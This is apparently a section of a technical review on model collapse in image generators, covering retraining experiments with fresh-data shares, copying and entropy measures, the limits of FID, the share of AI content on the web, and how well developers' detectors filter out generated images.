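Each model in these experiments started from the previous model's weights and trained for the equivalent of 20 passes over the real data, while the first version of the other diffusion model had trained for 1,000. One round could therefore change the model only slightly, so the results may understate the drift in a loop that trains every model from scratch.

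Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained GeoDiff, a diffusion model that generates three-dimensional shapes a given molecule can take, on 40,000 such shapes for drug-like molecules. Over eight rounds without fresh data, the test loss rose when generated shapes replaced the earlier data and stayed roughly constant when the researchers added them to it.

Replacing the data did almost all of its damage in the first round of training on generated shapes. Sampling error alone would build up more evenly, so the jump suggests a systematic difference between the real shapes and GeoDiff's output. However, the test loss measures how well the model handles real molecules, so it is only indirect evidence of the quality of generated molecules.

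*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) counts collapse as mitigated rather than prevented if the loop levels off at a quality no better than the first model's. According to the paper, pooling without fresh data and reusing a fixed real dataset only mitigate collapse, while fresh real data prevents it.

### Fixed fresh shares in an unlabelled pool

Turgeman and Tirer trained a diffusion model on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, then added 5,000 images to the training pool in each of eight further rounds. Fresh photographs made up 100%, 75%, 25% or 0% of each round's new images, and the latest model generated the rest. Training drew images uniformly from the pool, without labels distinguishing photographs from generated images.

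The last column of the table gives the FID of a model trained on the same number of photographs and no generated images.

| Fresh share | Photographs in final pool | Generated images in final pool | FID, round 1 | FID, round 3 | FID, round 9 | FID with photographs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45,000 | 0 | 33.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 75% | 35,000 | 10,000 | 33.8 | 17.1 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
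| 25% | 15,000 | 30,000 | 33.8 | 27.0 | above 27 | 13.8 |
| 0 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 33.8 | at least 33.8 | 39.7 | 33.8 |

In the runs with fresh data, every later model scored better than the first, and a higher fresh share gave a better score in every round from the third onwards. Without fresh data, FID rose to 39.7, though the increases became smaller towards the end. This agrees with the Gaussian result for pools without fresh data.

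Even so, the generated images reduced sample quality. Removing them would have improved the final FID by about 3 points at a fresh share of 75% and by more than 13 points at 25%. The model trained on 35,000 photographs and 10,000 generated images scored about as well as a model trained on 15,000 photographs alone, so the generated images cancelled the benefit of roughly 20,000 photographs.

The Gaussian theory predicts a smaller loss at that share. For estimating a Gaussian mean with the same batch sizes, the final pool would be as informative as about 27,000 real samples. At a fresh share of 25%, the theory gives about 6,900. That number is plausible for the image model, whose FID is between those of the models trained on 5,000 and 15,000 photographs and closer to that of the 5,000-photograph model.

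Synthetic data helped in Alemohammad and colleagues' unbiased simulations and in He and colleagues' analysis because those loops discard old real data. Turgeman and Tirer keep all the old real data in their pool, so the generated images only add errors.

The theory also predicts steady improvement at any fixed fresh share, but the 25% run stalled. Its FID was 27.0 in round 3 and still above 27 in round 9. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple training strategy or the small model may be responsible. The stall also coincides with a change in training method. They trained every model in the other runs from scratch, but from round 4 of this run they started each model from the previous one's weights and used a lower learning rate.

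Bias could also cause a stall. Whether the loop pools old data or discards it, a repeated error grows to 1/α times its original size, which is four times at a fresh share of 25% and 1.3 times at 75%. A run at 25% that trains every model from scratch would help separate the two explanations.

Turgeman and Tirer ran each loop only once, and repeated runs of the same model could differ by about 0.5 FID points, so the large differences in the table are reliable but small changes between rounds are not. They also used 5,000 held-out photographs to choose when to stop training each model. Even the loop without fresh data had some guidance from real images, which may have slowed its decline.

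### From new pictures to copies

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, studied whether retrained diffusion models still produce new images or copy their training data. They measured the distance from each generated image to the nearest training image, using features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image-recognition network. They called the average distance the *generalization score*. A low score means the generated images lie close to training images.

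Six pure loops started from between 1,024 and 32,768 CIFAR-10 photographs. With the largest set, the first models produced new images, but after several rounds later models only reproduced their training images. With 1,024 photographs, the model copied its training images from the start. The score fell almost exponentially, and more slowly for larger sets.

Shi and colleagues link this change to a fall in the entropy of the training data, meaning how widely the images spread over the space of possible images. They estimated it with a standard nearest-neighbour formula,

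entropy ≈ constant + d × average of log ε(x),

where ε(x) is the distance from image x to its nearest neighbour in the same training set, d is the dimension, and the constant depends only on d and the number of images. If every nearest-neighbour distance halves, the estimate falls by d ln 2.

The average distance between neighbours fell almost exponentially and was small after ten rounds, while the total variance hardly changed. The generated images had formed many tight clusters that together still covered about the same area. Variance can therefore stay nearly unchanged long after a retraining loop has started to produce repeated images. For example, if a model simply redrew its training images at random, then after one round with 32,768 images, about 63% of the images would have an exact duplicate in the new set, but the variance would fall by only about 0.003% on average.

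Across dataset sizes and rounds, entropy correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of the generalization score. Part of this correlation comes from the definitions, because both quantities depend on distances to the nearest training image. If a training set consists of tight clusters, even a perfect model generating new samples from those clusters will get a low score. Comparing the score with the typical distance between training images would distinguish copying from the effect of tight clustering. The paper's side-by-side pictures are better evidence of copying than the correlation is.

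To slow the decline, Shi and colleagues choose training images that lie far apart. Their greedy method starts with a random image and repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from all the images already chosen. In a loop with no real data, they generated twice as many images as they needed and trained on different fractions of them. Training on all of them gave an FID of 49.5, training on 80% gave 38.2, and training on 20% gave 56.0. Spreading out the data helped even without real data, as long as enough images remained.

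In another experiment, they selected each training set from a pool of photographs and all earlier generated images. After eight rounds, the greedy method reached an FID of 44.7, compared with 75.7 for random selection. But the greedy method also raised the real share. With faces, photographs made up 65% of its selection in round eight, compared with 12.5% under random selection. Generated images cluster together and photographs lie farther apart, so the method partly selects for real data. The higher real share could account for much of the improvement.

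Their test with fresh data covers only one round. A model trained on 32,768 photographs had an FID of 28.0. They then added 10,000 fresh photographs and 10,000 generated images to the original set and trained a new model on 40,000 images drawn at random from the combined set. On average, that draw contains about 32,400 photographs and 7,600 generated images, so the new model was trained on nearly as many photographs as the first. Its FID was worse, at 30.8, which agrees with the harm that Turgeman and Tirer found. Choosing the 40,000 images with the entropy-based method gave an FID of 27.5, but this improvement over the original model is too small to mean much without repeated runs.

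### Why the loops drift in different directions

Retrained models can become noisy, blurred or repetitive. The table compares the main kinds of drift. In the rows with a real share, the real dataset was fixed.

| Study | Model and data | What changed over the rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Alemohammad and colleagues | Diffusion, digits, pure loop, τ = 1 | Clusters merged and digits became illegible |
| Alemohammad and colleagues | Diffusion, digits, pure loop, τ = 0.8 | Digits stayed legible but lost nearly all variety |
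| Alemohammad and colleagues | StyleGAN2, faces, pure loop, τ = 1 | A cross-hatched pattern grew stronger |
| Bertrand and colleagues | Diffusion, eight Gaussian clusters, pure loop | Each cluster shrank towards its centre |
| Bertrand and colleagues | EDM, photographs, at least 50% real | Precision fell and recall rose |
| Bertrand and colleagues | Flow matching, CIFAR-10, at least 50% real | Precision rose and recall fell |
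| Shi and colleagues | Diffusion, CIFAR-10, pure loop | Images formed tight clusters and repeated training data |
| Khelifa and colleagues | Diffusion, CIFAR-10, fixed fresh shares | Pictures lost fine detail |

The sampler affects how samples degrade. In the first two rows, Alemohammad and colleagues used the same kind of network, the same data and the same policy, and changed only the strength of guidance. That change determined whether the digits became illegible or repetitive.

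The direction also depends on the estimator, meaning the model family and its training procedure. EDM and the flow-matching model trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs under the same data policy, yet precision and recall moved in opposite directions. Their samplers also differ, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training. In simpler models, estimation alone can widen or narrow the distribution. A kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on every data point, widens it each round, while the two-layer network that Cui and colleagues analysed narrows it. The number of training images also matters. Shi and colleagues' network copied its training images from the start when it had 1,024 of them, but not when it had 32,768.

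The data policy seems to affect mainly the speed and extent of the drift. StyleGAN2 developed the same cross-hatched pattern when the real faces stayed in the training set, but it was less prominent. Shi and colleagues also found that the generalization score fell when they kept old data. They couldn't tell whether it would level off, because they had fewer than ten rounds.

The digit and CIFAR-10 diffusion experiments contradict each other less than they seem to. A model can copy its training images while those images get worse, and Shi and colleagues did see quality decline in their largest loop. Alemohammad and colleagues didn't measure the distance to the nearest training image, so their illegible digits may have been close copies of illegible digits from the previous round.

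None of these studies reports the uniform grain that early stopping alone would produce. EDM's falling precision and rising recall are consistent with noise slightly widening the distribution, but other errors could also cause them. An experiment that varied the sampler, the estimator and the fresh share separately could identify the cause. Turgeman and Tirer varied only the fresh share and reported only FID, so the direction of drift in their runs is unknown.

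### What FID misses

FID depends only on the mean and covariance of image features, so it can miss the clustering that Shi and colleagues found. If the clusters are spread out like the original data, both quantities can stay nearly the same while the images within each cluster become almost identical.

Copying can go unnoticed for the same reason. A model that reproduced a large set of real training photographs would have an excellent FID. Comparing its output with held-out photographs wouldn't help much, because two large random samples of photographs have nearly the same mean and covariance. When Shi and colleagues ran loops with small training sets, image quality didn't noticeably decline, but duplicates appeared and parts of the original data disappeared.

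Rare subjects have little influence on FID. If a model stops producing a subject that appears in 1% of photographs, the average features move by about 1% of the distance between that subject and the rest. FID squares this shift, so the shift adds about 0.0001 of the squared distance to the score.

A single score can also hide a trade-off between quality and variety. In an MNIST loop that Shi and colleagues ran for eight rounds, guidance improved FID from 74.4 to 66.2, although the digits within each class had become nearly identical. Adding their selection method restored much of the variety and lowered FID to 22.4.

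FID also varies with the number of generated images used to compute it and the choice of reference set. Turgeman and Tirer's best model scored 9.7 with 10,000 generated images and the test set as the reference, but 5.1 with 50,000 images and the training set. This difference is larger than the increase in FID they found from training on generated images at a fresh share of 75%.

Precision and recall fill some of these gaps. Alemohammad and colleagues refitted a mixture of 25 small clusters to its own samples for 2,000 rounds and compared measures of diversity. Recall followed the gradual loss of clusters more closely than total variance did. But recall compares generated images with real ones, so a model that copied every real training photograph could score well. Detecting copies requires comparing samples directly with the training set, including its generated images in later rounds, because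 the model may copy those instead of photographs.

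## What is known about deployed image models and web data

Researchers set the fresh share in advance in their experiments, but a developer who collects images from the web has to guess it. The share depends on how much of the new material online is generated, how much of that the developer removes, and how many generated images the developer adds on purpose.

### How much of the web is generated

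The best web-wide figure is for text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by using pages from before 2022, when nearly all flagged pages must have been false alarms. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones, so a developer's choice of sites affects how much AI text they collect.

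These figures describe everything online at one time, whereas α describes only the data that are new in each round. New pages contain more AI text than the web as a whole. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) reports signs of AI authorship in over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release.

A search found no comparable figure for images. The available counts each cover one platform or one topic. In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify about 2.5 million images from posts on the 2024 US election. It labeled 12.3% of the images it could classify as AI-generated. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.96 on a test set with equal numbers of real and generated images, but this score doesn't separate generated images it missed from real images it labeled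 as generated. The true share on X would be about 13% if all its errors were of the first kind and about 4% if they were all of the second.

According to *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), AI imagery appeared in about 25% of top TikTok search results in Spain, Germany and Poland, but in 4.9% of those on Instagram. Ranking algorithms choose these results, so they may not represent what people post. Counts that rely on human judgement can also be inaccurate because some AI images are hard to recognise. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to separate difficult Midjourney pictures from real images, and they were right 54% of the time.

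Web crawls also provide indirect evidence. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, counted addresses in Common Crawl from Civitai and Liblib, two sites where people share AI images, and found a rapid increase from 2023. The count confirms that generated images reach the archives developers use, but it doesn't measure their share of all images.

A fresh share of 75% to 95% before any filtering would fit the platform figures, though for the web as a whole this range is little more than a guess. Within it, the theory predicts only modest accumulation, with a repeated bias growing by a third at α = 0.75 and by 5% at α = 0.95.

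### What developers remove and what they add

Several developers of recent image models try to remove generated images before training. Tencent started with more than 10 billion images for HunyuanImage 3.0 and kept less than 45% after all filtering. According to the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), AI images distort the natural distribution of the data and impair convergence. Tencent used an automatic detector and dropped every image from sources with a high proportion of AI content. Removing whole sources can catch images that the detector misses, and may work well if generated images are concentrated in a small share of sources. This was the case on X, where about 10% of the users who shared AI images accounted for 80% of them.

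The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) reports that about 5% of Qwen-Image's training data is synthetic, all of it text that software rendered onto images in a controlled way. The Qwen team excluded pictures from other AI models because of visual artefacts, distorted text, biases and hallucinations. A survey, *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), lists three newer models, Z-Image, FireRed-Image-Edit and Wan-Image, whose developers also use a dedicated AI-image classifier. The developers of a video restoration model described in *LPM* (2026) also removed AI images to avoid biasing the model towards synthetic textures.

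"Synthetic data" can mean text rendered by a program, which contains none of an earlier image model's errors. A developer can train on 5% synthetic data of this kind without a retraining loop.

Meituan's *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) states in its introduction that the team excluded all AI-generated data from pre-training and the intermediate training stage, but its section on data synthesis says the team added generated images of rare concepts and styles to the intermediate stage at a low ratio. Small add-on networks, each trained on a limited number of examples, produced these images. The team then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of real photographs and generated images that experts had selected by hand. In the last stage, it used an AI-image detector as a reward, training the model to make pictures that the detector classified as real.

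All of these accounts come from the developers themselves. They contain little information about the best-known commercial systems, most of which are closed, as Tencent's team points out.

### How well the filters work

Neither Tencent nor Meituan gives an error rate where it describes its detector, so the closest evidence comes from tests of published detectors. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 of these on images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026. As released, most detectors performed close to chance, and the best was right 55.4% of the time. Many labelled nearly every image real. After training on 12,660 images from the benchmark, half of them from the same 26 generators, the best detector was right 88.5% of the time.

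Zhou and colleagues had better results with a simpler method. They trained only a linear classifier on the output of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. It averaged 94% on four collections of images from social media and online communities, while the same method with DINOv2 reached 64%. They attribute the improvement largely to the generated images in newer networks' web training data. The method did poorly on heavily recompressed images and on photographs only partly edited with AI.

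The table shows what some of these detectors would do to a crawl in which 25% of the images are generated. The last row uses error rates averaged over Zhou and colleagues' four collections, and the other rows use Ding and colleagues' results.

| Detector | Generated images removed | Real images wrongly removed | Generated share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, as released | 0.1% | 0.7% | 25% |
| FreqNet, as released | 33% | 22% | 22% |
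| MAFDNet, trained on the benchmark | 87% | 10% | 4.5% |
| LTD, trained on the benchmark | 98% | 24% | 1% |
| DINOv3 with a linear classifier | 94% | 6% | 2% |

A good detector therefore makes a large difference, and it would matter more if most images in the crawl were generated. If 90% were generated, filtering with MAFDNet's error rates would leave a fresh share of 44%. A repeated bias would then grow to 2.3 times its original size, compared with ten times without filtering.

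Generated images are probably harder to detect in real crawls. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) chose generated images that closely resembled real ones, then compressed, resized and otherwise altered both. They measured how often a detector gives a generated image a higher score than a real one, where chance is 0.5. The best conventional detector reached 0.550 as released, and the best one trained on their data reached 0.752. Much of the loss came from detectors flagging real images as generated.

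Detectors also become less effective over time. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) tested detectors on images from X and found that they caught fewer AI images each year from 2023 to 2025, while false alarms stayed about the same.

Watermarks avoid some of these errors, but only if generators add them and websites preserve them. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026), OpenAI's checker found a watermark in 36 of 200 GPT-Image-2 images collected from X and in none of the non-AI images. OpenAI was still introducing the watermark at the time, which explains many of the misses. X had stripped the metadata recording where the files came from.

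Wrongly removing real images can bias the dataset as well as shrink it. If a detector tends to flag smooth or heavily processed photographs, these will be underrepresented in the remaining "real" data. By the theorem of Wang and colleagues, more rounds wouldn't correct a constant bias of this kind. Removing images with other filters can also do substantial harm. In an experiment in the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), additional filters on properties such as brightness and aspect ratio reduced overall quality, and a score for rendering text fell from 0.52 to 0.12.

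### Has a deployed model degraded?

The closest evidence of harm comes from LongCat-Image, whose team at Meituan found that even a small fraction of generated images in the training data gave the model's pictures a "plastic" or "greasy" texture. They write that such images make the model settle early on a narrow solution, which limits how realistic later fine-tuning can make its pictures. In that passage, they don't give the size of the fraction or a measured comparison of models trained with and without generated images.

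If the observation is right, the theory only partly covers it. A perfect learner whose training set contained 2% greasy pictures would produce greasy pictures 2% of the time. An effect on most of the output would have to come from how the network trains, which the results for perfect learning leave out. The damage would also come from a single round. Meituan found the problem during development and removed the images, so this isn't evidence of a released model getting worse over several generations. Tencent's statement about convergence has the same limitation.

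An artificial, uniform look may also come from human art or from generated images chosen deliberately, as well as from images that slipped past a filter. Meituan's team reports that too many illustrations, cartoons and anime pictures early in training make a model worse at producing realistic photographs, and it limited such art to about 0.5% of the pre-training data. The team also reports that the consistent style of its hand-picked generated images helps the model converge quickly in fine-tuning.

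The yellow tint of many ChatGPT images is by itself weak evidence of model collapse, although people often attribute it to the model training on its own pictures. Retraining on generated images can strengthen a tint, but something else has to cause it first, such as a preference for warm colours in the fine-tuning data or an error in the component that turns the model's internal representation into pixels. If each generation introduced the same tint again and 75% of the training data were fresh, retraining would make the tint only a third stronger. Showing that retraining was responsible would require knowing what OpenAI trained on, or finding that the tint grew over successive models as the share of generated images rose.

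### How real pipelines differ from the loop

In the basic loop, a model trains on a random sample of its predecessor's output. On the web, people choose which pictures to post, which probably increases drift in style and subject. Suppose 30% of photographs show warm evening light, and people are twice as likely to post a generated picture if it has that light. If each model learned perfectly, the share would stay at 30% without selection, but with selection it would settle at 36% if the fresh share α is 0.75 and at 86% if α is 0.1. Selection also reduces drift in visible defects, because people rarely post portraits in which a hand has six fingers. Its effect on quality therefore varies, but it is likely to reduce variety, especially if a few heavy users do most of the posting.

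When many models feed one web, the effect depends on whether they have the same biases. Suppose ten models train on a common pool with a fresh share of 10%, and each has its own constant bias. A typical model ends up with about 3.3 times its own bias if the biases are unrelated, because they partly cancel in the pool, and ten times if they are identical, the same as if it trained alone. Real models share components. For example, LongCat-Image uses the transformer architecture and image decoder of FLUX.1-dev, another company's model, so any error in the decoder could appear in the output of both. Nobody seems to have measured how similar the biases of deployed models are, so the net effect is unknown. Even when the biases cancel, the theory for networks of models predicts that the models will become more alike.

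A dataset that keeps old data as it grows should lead to less drift than a loop that discards it. Most web photographs from before 2022, when generated images were rare, are also still online. A developer can treat those photographs as labelled real data and give them extra weight. However, the photographs can't show anything that appeared later, and a growing dataset improves slowly if most new images are generated.

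The effect of deliberately adding generated images is unclear. Meituan's generated images of rare subjects might prevent the gradual loss of such subjects that occurs when a model is retrained only on its own samples. But they come from networks trained on few examples, so they could also make each rare subject less varied.

Architectures also improve between rounds, which should reduce drift. A better model adds a smaller error, and its errors are less likely to repeat those of an older design. Its pictures also do less harm in later training sets. However, more realistic pictures are harder to filter out, so more of them may remain in the data.

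### Why better models don't refute the theory

Image generators have improved while generated images have spread online. This is compatible with the theory, which describes how errors pass from one round to the next and doesn't imply that each model must be worse than the last. Suppose an old model has a bias of 1 and a new design adds a bias of 0.5. If a quarter of the new model's training images come from the old one, its total bias is 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 = 0.75. This is lower than the old model's bias, but 50% higher than the new model's would be with only real images.

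In Turgeman and Tirer's run with 25% fresh photographs, the architecture stayed the same and later models also beat the first one, but they were still worse than they would have been without the generated images. Comparing successive commercial models can't reveal this kind of loss, because developers change the architecture, the amount of data and the fine-tuning at the same time.

Improvements in image models are evidence against the stronger claim that web contamination already does enough harm to outweigh everything else developers change. If the share of fresh data is as high as the platform figures suggest, and the data is also filtered, the theory gives no reason to expect that much harm yet.
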